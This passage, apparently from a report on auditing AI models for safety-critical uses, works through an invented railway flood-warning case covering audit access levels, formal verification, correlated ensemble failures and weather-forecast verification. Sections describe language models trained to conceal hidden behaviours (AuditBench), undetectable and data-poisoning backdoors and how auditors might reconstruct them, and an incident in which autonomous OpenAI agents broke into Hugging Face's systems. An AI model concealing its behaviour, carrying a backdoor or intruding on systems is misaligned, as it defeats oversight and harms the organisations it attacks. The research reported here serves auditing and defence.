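In results from 2026, deeper access was essential for detecting manipulated answers and useful for detecting lies, but it added little to the fairness audit or to the descriptions of stroke models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested deeper access on 56 language models that they had trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

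With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. No tool that read or altered the models' internals did as well, and one designed to push the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. Some white-box tools helped on the models that were easier to audit, but the agent often underused its tools or couldn't tell signal from noise. The results therefore reflect today's tools and this particular agent as much as the level of access. In a 2025 exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's parameters and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not.

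Casper and colleagues were right that deeper access lets auditors run more tests, but auditors do not always learn more from those tests. An auditor who has to bargain with a supplier for access should first decide what they need to find out. For the railway's closed model, records of how it performed in past floods may be more useful than its parameters.

### What has to be trusted

Because access varies so much, Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose in every audit what they could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further by defining four AI Assurance Levels, which set out what readers must trust for an audit's conclusion to hold.

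| Level | Typical audit | What readers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access, some scores and a few internal documents | The company's own statements, largely at face value |
| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, interviews across departments | That the areas sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors |
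| 3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or has broken well-studied cryptography |

At Level 1, auditors can catch obvious failures but not a gap between what the documents describe and what staff do. At Level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. At Level 3, they should be able to detect most concealment, and a Level 4 audit is meant to withstand a determined, well-funded attempt to cheat.

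When the proposal appeared in January 2026, only Level 1 was achievable. The proposal projected that Level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026 and that Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, range from $300,000–600,000 for a Level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

In practice, auditors can have much less access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

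The levels are meant for companies that build the most advanced AI, but readers of the railway's audit also need to know what they must trust. If the railway's auditor queries the closed model for three weeks and reads the supplier's documents, the conclusion depends on those documents being accurate and on the supplier running the version the auditor queried in service.

### Explanations and formal proofs

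Full access to a model still leaves limits on what an auditor can find. Auditors often use it to explain a single prediction by calculating how much each input contributed. An explanation can reveal a fault. If a flood model's answer depended on the gauge's serial number, the railway would have good reason to reject the model. A sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because it covers one prediction and doesn't show how the model will treat the next storm. It also doesn't show whether the inputs are correct. If debris jammed the gauge at Mill Bridge while the track was under water, an explanation would correctly attribute the answer "no flood" to a low river reading, but it wouldn't show that the reading was wrong.

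An accurate description of a whole model doesn't show that the model is right either. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra write a simplified formula for each stroke model, and on average the formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, but only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. Much of what it had correctly identified in the models was noise they had learned.

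Formal verification can cover many inputs at once. It is a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property for every input within stated bounds. Suppose the track at Mill Bridge floods when the river reaches 43.00 metres, and a very simple model calculates

score = 4 × (river level in metres − 42.90) + 0.05 × (rainfall in mm per hour)

and predicts a flood if the score is above zero. The railway wants proof that the model predicts a flood whenever the river reading is between 43.00 and 45.00 metres and rainfall is between 0 and 100 mm per hour. The score rises with both inputs, so it is lowest at 43.00 metres and no rain, where it is 4 × 0.10 = 0.4. That is above zero, so the property holds for every combination within the bounds, including those that no one has tested.

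To prove a property of a neural network, software calculates the range of values each layer can produce from the range of the layer before. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so the software may fail to prove a property that is true. Exact methods avoid this problem, but they can take too long to be practical on a large network.

Even a successful proof covers only the property that was stated. If river levels come out 30 cm too low, as they did after the unrecorded refit of the gauge, the model receives 42.70 when the river reaches 43.00 metres. If no rain is falling at the bridge, the score is then −0.8 and the model predicts dry track. This doesn't contradict the proof, because 42.70 lies outside its bounds. The railway would like to prove that the model predicts a flood whenever one is coming, but that depends on the river, the gauge and the state of the drains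 as well as the model. A proof can therefore support one claim in a safety case, but other evidence has to show that the inputs are correct and that the property is the right one to require.

### Faults that no feasible audit can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can plant backdoors that no auditor with realistic computing power can detect. Such a backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change a model's answer by slightly altering the input.

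Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box result applies to any classifier. Even an auditor who could query both the original and the sabotaged version could not feasibly find an input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures. The researchers proved their white-box result only for two simple types of model. For these, an auditor who has the parameters and all the training data still cannot tell a sabotaged model from an honestly trained one. This proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer and that the developer controls the random numbers used in training. The researchers left open whether the white-box result extends to other popular training methods.

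The theorem also limits attempts to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer. Suppose a training method always produced models with this property, but a developer could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them. No fast test could pass every model without a backdoor and fail the one with it, because that test would detect the backdoor.

For a railway, such a backdoor is a threat of sabotage rather than ordinary error. The inputs that trigger it must be extremely rare in normal data, or routine testing would expose it, so the backdoor would hardly change how often the model misses natural floods. To exploit it, an attacker would need both the key and a way to alter the gauge readings or other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the inputs to disrupt the trigger, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's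 changes can be. Further training may not remove the backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that attackers cannot hide every backdoor this well. Some attackers can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, a common form of data poisoning. In that case, an auditor with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out which inputs trigger the backdoor by repeating the attacker's training procedure. If the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor of this kind that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the auditor's examples must include inputs that trigger the backdoor, and access to the model does not by itself provide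 them.

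## Why models in an ensemble fail together

Auditing each model separately, however thoroughly, would not show how often an ensemble is wrong. Suppose an auditor had full access to the railway's three flood models and confirmed that each misses one flood in 1,000. The railway slows trains if at least two models predict a flood, so the ensemble misses a flood when two or more models miss it. The auditor could not calculate how often that happens from the models' individual miss rates alone.

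### The voting calculation

Suppose first that the models miss floods independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. Two particular models miss a flood that the third detects with probability 0.001² × 0.999, and there are three such pairs. Adding the chance that all three miss gives

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 floods in a million.

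Now suppose that all the misses fall on the hardest 1% of floods, perhaps those from sudden cloudbursts, and that each model misses 10% of these. Each model's overall record is unchanged, because 0.01 × 0.1 is still one in 1,000. Even if the models miss independently within this hard group, the vote fails with probability

0.01 × (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) = 0.00028

or 280 floods in a million, more than 90 times as many. The table repeats the calculation for other ways of distributing the same number of misses.

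| Where the misses fall | Share of those floods each model misses | Missed by each model, per million floods | Missed by the vote, per million floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all floods | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 |
| Hardest 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 30 |
| Hardest 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 280 |
| Hardest 0.2% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hardest 0.125% | 80% | 1,000 | 1,120 |

In the last row, the vote does worse than a single model because two models that miss a flood usually outvote the one that detects it. The vote could fail even more often, up to 1,500 times per million floods, because the three models make 3,000 misses in total and each failed vote requires at least two. The models' individual records are compatible with any number of failed votes from 0 to 1,500.

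On a network with 20 floods a year, missing 3 floods in a million means one missed flood in about 17,000 years, or 7 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. That falls in the SIL 4 band if everything else in the safety function works perfectly. At 280 misses in a million, the railway misses a flood about every 180 years, which is only SIL 2.

### Why some inputs defeat many models

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs tend to fail together even when separate teams write them. Some inputs are harder than others, and the hard ones tend to be hard for every team.

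To apply their argument to the railway, imagine all the models that competent teams might build to predict its floods. Let d be the difficulty of a particular flood, meaning the share of those models that would miss it. If the railway picks two of the models at random, with neither choice affecting the other, both miss that flood with probability d × d. The chance that both miss a randomly chosen flood is therefore the average of d² over all floods. The variance of d is, by definition, the average of d² minus the square of the average of d, so

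chance that both miss = (average of d)² + variance of d

If models failed independently, the chance that two randomly chosen models both miss a flood would be the square of the average miss rate. The actual chance is that square plus the variance in difficulty across floods, where a flood's difficulty is the chance that a randomly chosen model misses it. The variance is zero only if every flood is equally hard. When difficulty varies, two models miss the same flood more often than independence predicts, even if they were developed separately.

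In the example with the hardest 1% of floods, each model has a 10% chance of missing one of those floods and never misses any other. If d is a model's chance of missing a given flood, the average of d is 0.001, and the square of that average is 0.000001. The average of d² is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, so the variance of d is 0.000099. If two models err independently on any given flood, they both miss the same flood 100 times in a million, compared with once in a million if all floods were equally hard and the average of d were the same. The variance accounts for 99% of those joint misses.

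Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried invented distributions. In one, the average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and 10% of versions failed on the hardest inputs. A vote of five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, but would have reduced them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five under independence. They also proved that voting does at least as well as a single version on average if no input causes more than half of the versions to fail.

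The formula gives the average over all the pairs of models the railway might have picked. Two particular models may never miss the same flood, or may always miss the same ones, so an auditor has to measure how often they miss the same flood.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same range of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different ones. A flood that is hard for a model built by method A may then be easy for one built by method B, and the formula becomes

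chance that both miss = (average of d for A) × (average of d for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if floods that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose a model based on river gauges misses 10% of flash floods on small streams, which make up 1% of all floods. A model based on weather forecasts misses 10% of snowmelt floods, which make up a different 1%. Each model misses one flood in 1,000, but they never miss the same one. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same flood once in a million floods. The same reasoning supports pairing a model with a simple monitor that works in a different way.

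Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems that work as long as any one version works. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can check in practice. The railway could switch from voting to the first kind of system by slowing trains whenever any one model predicts a flood. The system would then miss a flood only if all three models missed it. In the example of the hardest 1%, that happens 10 times in a million, compared with 280 for two-out-of-three voting. This change would also cause more false alarms.

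### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each answer. By the 1980s, engineers were relying on versions of this idea. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Comparing programs reveals a fault only if their results differ, so the method depends on the programs rarely making the same mistake.

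In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification, whose ambiguities had been removed during earlier use, and agreed not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

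Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs written at different universities also failed together, one pair of them on 325 inputs. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. About half of the 45 faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification.

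The result showed that nobody could calculate the reliability of a vote by multiplying the programs' failure rates. They cautioned that it concerned one problem and short programs, and that it did not show that voting never works.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Human teams are expensive, so for a long time only a few critical systems used N-version programming. AI coding agents can now write dozens of versions cheaply, so in 2026 two research groups tested whether those versions fail independently.

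In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the original missile specification. They produced 69 programs using combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests.

| Result on a million inputs | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
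| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Joint failures predicted by independence | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents made fewer errors than the students, but many of their errors also coincided. The main cause was a pair of conditions that require finding the smallest circle enclosing three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Changing the language or the agent didn't remove the problem. Even among programs in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

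Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. Much of this drop came from outvoting the single worst program, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures each. The 115 joint failures predicted under independence amount to about 0.1 for each pair of programs, so a group of three, which contains three pairs, should have failed about 0.3 times. The actual average was roughly 400 times that.

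In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models, none of them among the largest frontier systems. Voting raised reliability, defined as the share of problems on which a program passes every test, from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five.

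They then divided the actual gain by the gain that independence would have allowed. The result was 43% for three programs and 44% for five, but only 27% and 24% when all the programs came from one model. Using different programming languages helped slightly, and varying the prompts made almost no difference. This calculation treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard, so the shortfall includes the effect of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

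Nogueira and colleagues also found that the best pair of models reached 0.97, while the best single model reached 0.98. An operator who can identify the best model may therefore do better using it alone than combining models by vote. The railway can't tell which of its three models is best, because their records are identical.

### Correlated errors in machine-learning models

These experiments tested programs that people or agents wrote, whereas a flood model learns its rule from data. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured how the errors of trained models are correlated. For numerical predictions they used Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 0 if the errors have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.

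Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 16,512 records of California house prices and tested them on another 4,128. Every pair had positively correlated errors. Three of the methods, including two built from decision trees, had correlations above 0.7, which they count as strong. They also trained eight models of one type, leaving a different input, such as the age of the housing, out of each. These models' errors were also moderately to strongly correlated, so removing one input evidently did little to make the models different.

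For classification, the researchers used φK, a correlation measure suited to right-or-wrong answers. On 500 test images of common objects, two image-recognition networks of similar design were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with other kinds of model. Correlations were more widespread among large language models that the researchers adapted to classify financial news. The experiments were small, and the researchers did not try to maximize the models' accuracy, so the figures may not apply to a well-tuned flood model.

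A correlation that looks weak by this standard can still make an ensemble's vote unreliable when failures are rare. In the example of the hardest 1% of floods, Pearson's coefficient between two models' misses is about 0.1, but both models miss the same flood 100 times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

It is unclear whether better models fail together more or less often. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

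### The flight plan that stopped two computers

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components for one shared reason. Identical copies are the extreme case, because an input that makes one fail makes the other fail too. On 28 August 2023, both copies of the system that processes flight plans for Britain's airspace failed on the same input. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains the sequence of events.

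An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans to European countries, added extra waypoints as usual and forwarded it. The British software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the exit from UK airspace before the entry, treated the data as corrupt and shut down to keep the data from reaching controllers.

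The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down in the same way. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The backup therefore protected against a broken computer but not a mistake in the program.

Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system handled about 800 an hour at busy times. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75–100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the disruption, because controllers restricted traffic to what they could handle.

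NATS (2023), the air traffic control company, said the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans in five years without encountering this combination. NATS's specification required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the necessary logic. A second team working from the same specification might have included it, although Knight and Leveson's results suggest that nobody could count on that.

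NATS told the review that the main obstacle to using different software was the cost of developing, integrating and assuring it. A cheaper precaution would have been to keep the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have done this.

### How to find what models share

Models can fail together because they share code, training data, inputs or a specification, and each calls for a different measurement.

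**Code.** An auditor can compare the models' bills of materials and the hashes of their files, and count identical copies as one model. If a supplier won't provide these, the auditor can send the models unusual inputs and see whether they crash on the same ones. Matching crashes suggest common code, although their absence doesn't rule it out. Separate suppliers are weak evidence of separate code. Ghanem points out that two companies can have different staff, managers and budgets but license the same model.

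**Training data.** With access to both datasets, an auditor can calculate what share of the records appears in both. Without it, the auditor can look for the effect in the models' errors. Ghanem proposes a ratio for a program's builder and checker that also works for two flood models:

observed rate of joint misses ÷ (miss rate of one × miss rate of the other)

The ratio would be 1 if the models missed floods independently, but it is 100 in the example of the hardest 1%. Joint misses are so rare that the railway would need thousands of known floods to estimate the ratio directly. It could instead use errors in predicted water levels, since every flood provides one.

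The ratio may be high only because some floods are hard for every model to predict, so the auditor should compare floods of similar difficulty. Nogueira and colleagues did something like this by separating ordinary tests from edge cases, and about two-thirds of program pairs still overlapped significantly on the ordinary tests. To test whether shared training data are the cause, the railway could retrain its own model without the shared records and see whether the ratio falls.

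Shared tests can have a similar effect to shared training data. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable but the versions less diverse. If every supplier tunes its model on the same list of past floods, the floods that the models still miss may be the ones not on the list.

**Inputs.** Lineage records show which models use the same data. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) use such records to calculate the fewest upstream faults that can reach enough voters to decide the result. For the railway, that number is one because two of its three models use the same river gauge. If the gauge sticks in one flood in 10,000, that fault alone could cause up to 100 missed floods in a million, compared with the 3 expected if the models failed independently. Runs of a weather ensemble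 also share much of their starting data.

He and Yu prove that adding voters never raises this number if the votes needed to approve the risky action stay the same. On the railway, the risky action is running trains at full speed, which takes two predictions of "no flood". A fourth model with its own gauge therefore helps only if the railway also requires three such predictions, which would cause more false alarms. The number doesn't show how likely a fault is, and its accuracy depends on the records. If two gauges share a transmitter that the records don't show, the true number may be lower than the auditor thought.

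Models can fail together when they share a flawed specification. Suppose the railway defines a flood as water above the rails, and all three suppliers train their models to predict floods by that definition. Water just below the rails can still wash away the stones that support the track. All three models would then predict no flood, correctly under that definition, while a train ran onto unsupported track. Comparing the models can't reveal this problem, so the auditor has to compare the specification with records of actual damage and count the cases it excludes.

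An auditor can also look for ambiguity by asking separate teams to work out the right answer for borderline cases and counting how often their answers differ. Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' failures to an ambiguous rule about comparing angles. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers independently wrote two specifications, then checked mathematically that the two specifications agreed before anyone wrote a program.

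### Whether correlated ensembles are worth having

Correlated models can still be useful together. The railway's vote misses 280 floods in a million, and any one of its models misses 3.6 times as many. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), found clear evidence that combining different versions can be expected to improve reliability somewhat, but the size of the gain was disputed and hard to establish for any particular system. In the experiments with coding agents, voting likewise helped on average, but by much less than it would have if the models had failed independently, and a single strong model sometimes did better than the vote.

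The railway therefore has good reason to keep its vote, but it needs separate evidence for any reliability it claims from voting. If it knows only that each model misses one flood in 1,000, it cannot rule out that the vote misses 1,500 floods in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single model. Its safety case could not even claim that the vote is as reliable as one model.

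## Checking predictions against outcomes

Users can gather evidence of a closed model's reliability by storing each prediction and later comparing it with what happened. This requires no access to the model or its training data. The invented railway can't query the weather ensemble behind its third model, so this comparison is the only direct way to test the ensemble.

A railway checking flood forecasts has to store each one before anyone knows the outcome. It also has to decide in advance what counts as a flood and how early a warning must arrive to be useful. It must check the days without warnings too, or it will never find the missed floods. Finally, it has to compare the model with a simple baseline, such as a forecast based on the usual rainfall for the time of year, because a model that does no better isn't worth buying.

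### Calibration and spread

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Suppose the railway finds 200 occasions when a model put the chance of a flood at 30%. About 60 of them should have ended in a flood. If 120 did, the model understates the risk, and the railway can treat its "30%" as 60% without knowing what causes the error.

A calibrated model can still be useless. If a stretch of track floods on one day in 500, a model that predicts a 0.2% chance every day is calibrated but never gives a useful warning. Good forecasts also have to be sharp, meaning they give narrow ranges or probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

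Ensemble spread is the standard deviation of the members around their average. Over many forecasts, it should match the typical error of that average. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, describe another check, which ranks each outcome among the members. With 50 members, the outcome can fall in 51 positions, including below the lowest and above the highest, and each is equally likely if the ensemble is calibrated. The outcome should therefore fall outside the ensemble's range about 4% of the time (2 in 51). If it does 20% of the time, the ensemble is overconfident.

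### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures accuracy and spread together:

CRPS = mean distance of members from the outcome − ½ × mean distance between members

A lower score is better, and the score is in the same unit as the forecast. Suppose two three-member ensembles forecast rainfall, and 20 mm falls.

| Members (mm) | Mean distance from 20 mm | Half the mean distance between members | CRPS |
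|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| 5, 15, 25 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The mean distance between members covers all nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. For the first ensemble the nine distances add up to 16, so the mean is 16/9, or about 1.8, and half of that is 0.9.

The second ensemble scores better, even though its members are slightly further from the outcome on average, because its wider spread allowed for more uncertainty. A wider spread can also make the score worse: if 12 mm had fallen, the wide ensemble would have scored 3.2 and the narrow one 0.4. When a forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the size of the error, so an auditor can compare a supplier that gives one number with one that gives 50.

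Some forecasters leave out the pairs that match a member with itself. This "fair" version of the score removes a penalty for having few members and gives 6.7 and 1.7 in the example. An auditor comparing two suppliers' scores should therefore check that both used the same formula.

### How AIFS ENS makes 51 forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two global ensembles side by side. The older one, part of its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere. The newer one, AIFS ENS, is a neural network that ECMWF trained on records of past weather and put into operation in July 2025. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes how its first version works.

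1. The physics-based system combines observations into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere.
2. ECMWF makes 50 slightly altered copies of this estimate to represent uncertainty about it. The 51st forecast, called the control, starts from the unaltered estimate.
3. The network calculates the weather six hours later for each of the 51. It adds different random noise to each calculation, and its training determines how that noise changes the forecast.
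4. Each result becomes the input for the next six hours, and 60 such steps produce a 15-day forecast.

The 51 forecasts use the same parameters, so any error the network learned affects all of them. They differ only because of their starting conditions and the noise.

ECMWF trained the first version of AIFS ENS to minimise a form of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A good CRPS therefore partly reflects training that worked as intended, so an auditor should also check quantities the developer did not train for directly, such as the strongest wind in a storm. The second version replaced the first on 12 May 2026 and uses a revised training score. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, anyone may download the second version's parameters, but some of its final training data are not available to users.

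### Verification results for AIFS ENS

Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that, for forecasts several days ahead, the errors of ECMWF's AI models are typically 5–15% smaller than those of its physics-based models. Rainfall forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra warning.

Results for wind near the ground are mixed. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) compared a year of forecasts with weather station measurements and found AIFS ENS better than the physics-based ensemble for temperature but worse for wind. ECMWF's advisory committee later said the AI forecasts were better for wind, especially over Europe. Kocsis and Baran, who do not work for ECMWF, tested both ensembles at 9,246 stations worldwide in autumn 2025 and found that the CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse. The tests covered different periods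 and stations, which may explain some of the disagreement. AIFS ENS also has a coarser grid than the physics-based ensemble, with points about 30 km apart instead of 9 km.

At these stations, both ensembles did worse than a baseline that used the 50 most recent wind measurements. Kocsis and Baran then corrected the forecasts using the errors from the previous 60 days. The corrected forecasts beat the baseline for up to 11 days ahead, and most of the difference between the two ensembles disappeared. A user can correct a closed model's forecasts in this way. The railway could do it for rainfall at Mill Bridge if it had a rain gauge there.

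Whether AIFS ENS has the right spread also depends on the variable. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists too much spread for a range of variables, including the temperature about 1.5 km up. Kocsis and Baran found far too little spread for wind at the stations. An auditor therefore has to check the spread for the variable that the pipeline uses.

Extreme rain matters most to a railway, and in April 2025 Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson report that both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underpredicted the heaviest rain. AIFS ENS underpredicted it more, probably in part because its grid is coarser. A railway that slowed trains only when forecast rainfall exceeded a fixed threshold could have let them run at full speed, even with a good forecast of the storm's location.

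### A hybrid ensemble with shared starting conditions

NOAA's hybrid ensemble, HGEFS, combines 31 members of its physics-based ensemble, GEFS, with 31 members of an AI ensemble, AIGEFS. To build AIGEFS, NOAA retrained DeepMind's GraphCast on its own data and saved different sets of parameters during training, so that the members would not all use the same set. Earlier tests had shown that varying only the starting conditions gave too little spread, according to *Understanding Similarities and Differences Between Data-Driven AI Model-Based and Physics Model-Based Ensemble* (2025).

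*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, by the hybrid's developers Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), reports that the hybrid outperforms each of its halves on the CRPS, the error of the ensemble average and how well spread matches error. Ensemble size alone can account for a little of such a gain. In a calibrated ensemble with M members, the ordinary CRPS is on average 1 + 1/M times what it would be with unlimited members. Doubling M from 31 to 62 therefore lowers it by about 1.6%, even if the new members are of the same kind as the old ones. The fair version of the score removes this effect.

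NOAA's launch announcement, reprinted in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, describes the AI half's skill as comparable to that of GEFS in one passage and as 18 to 24 hours ahead in another. Outsiders can now look at the results themselves, because the National Weather Service began publishing charts of both ensembles' performance in June 2026, as its *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced.

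The two halves are not independent, because AIGEFS takes its starting estimates of the current atmosphere from GEFS. If the screening of weather observations misses a faulty instrument that makes the air over the Atlantic appear too dry, all 62 forecasts can start too dry. The AI half also learned from estimates of past atmospheric conditions that physics-based systems helped produce.

The comparison of the two kinds of ensemble used an experimental version of AIGEFS and covered two dates in 2024. The AIGEFS members disagreed most in largely the same places as the GEFS members, with a correlation of about 0.8. Two dates are too few to establish how similar the two ensembles are, but the railway should give their agreement less weight than agreement between ensembles that start from separate observations. AIFS ENS also depends on a physics-based system, ECMWF's, for its starting conditions.

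### Hurricane tracks and hurricane strength

An ensemble can improve on one measure and get worse on another. Wang and colleagues found that HGEFS predicts hurricane tracks appreciably better than GEFS, its physics-based half, but predicts intensity less well. On that evidence, a user who needs only wind strength would do better with GEFS alone.

Other AI ensembles have similar problems. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026). DeepMind's FGN predicted location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score. But FGN and an older DeepMind model, GenCast, tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The test included only cyclones that formed, so it could not measure how often the models predict cyclones that never form.

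The US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts after every season. It measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere. It does badly when storms are hard to predict, so measuring skill against it helps to separate good forecasting from an easy season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official Atlantic track forecasts for 2025 had a skill of 72% two days ahead. DeepMind's ensemble average did slightly better at up to three days. Many storms strengthened rapidly that season, and official intensity errors were larger than the five-year average.

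In October 2026, DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted landfall in Louisiana. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the forecasting center's blend of models. Forecasters at the center combine several models and decide what to tell the public.

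Forecasts that consistently underestimate intensity can be corrected afterwards. Verification had already shown this bias in ECMWF's single-forecast AI model. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, added a simple correction to the model, and the result rivalled the best operational forecasts of wind speed and central pressure from 12 hours to seven days ahead. Claude Fable 5 designed and built the whole correction in a few hours from one scientist's instructions.

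### Forecasts for aviation

Airlines depend on forecasts of icing, turbulence, fog and thunderstorms, and some of these hazards are hard to verify. *Integrating 'Trustworthy AI' Principles into Machine Learning for Aviation Weather Forecasting* (Chitson, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) describes the principles the Met Office has drawn up for its aviation products. They have guided systems that detect storm clouds at British airfields, forecast storms worldwide and check airfield forecasts against what happened. The team uses methods that explain a model's predictions and tries to build on the Met Office's existing process for taking conventional forecasts from research into service.

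The Met Office has also worked with the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, on what the industry would need to use machine learning safely. The principles are the Met Office's own, so following them does not amount to regulatory approval. Chitson and colleagues list that approval as one of the remaining hurdles.
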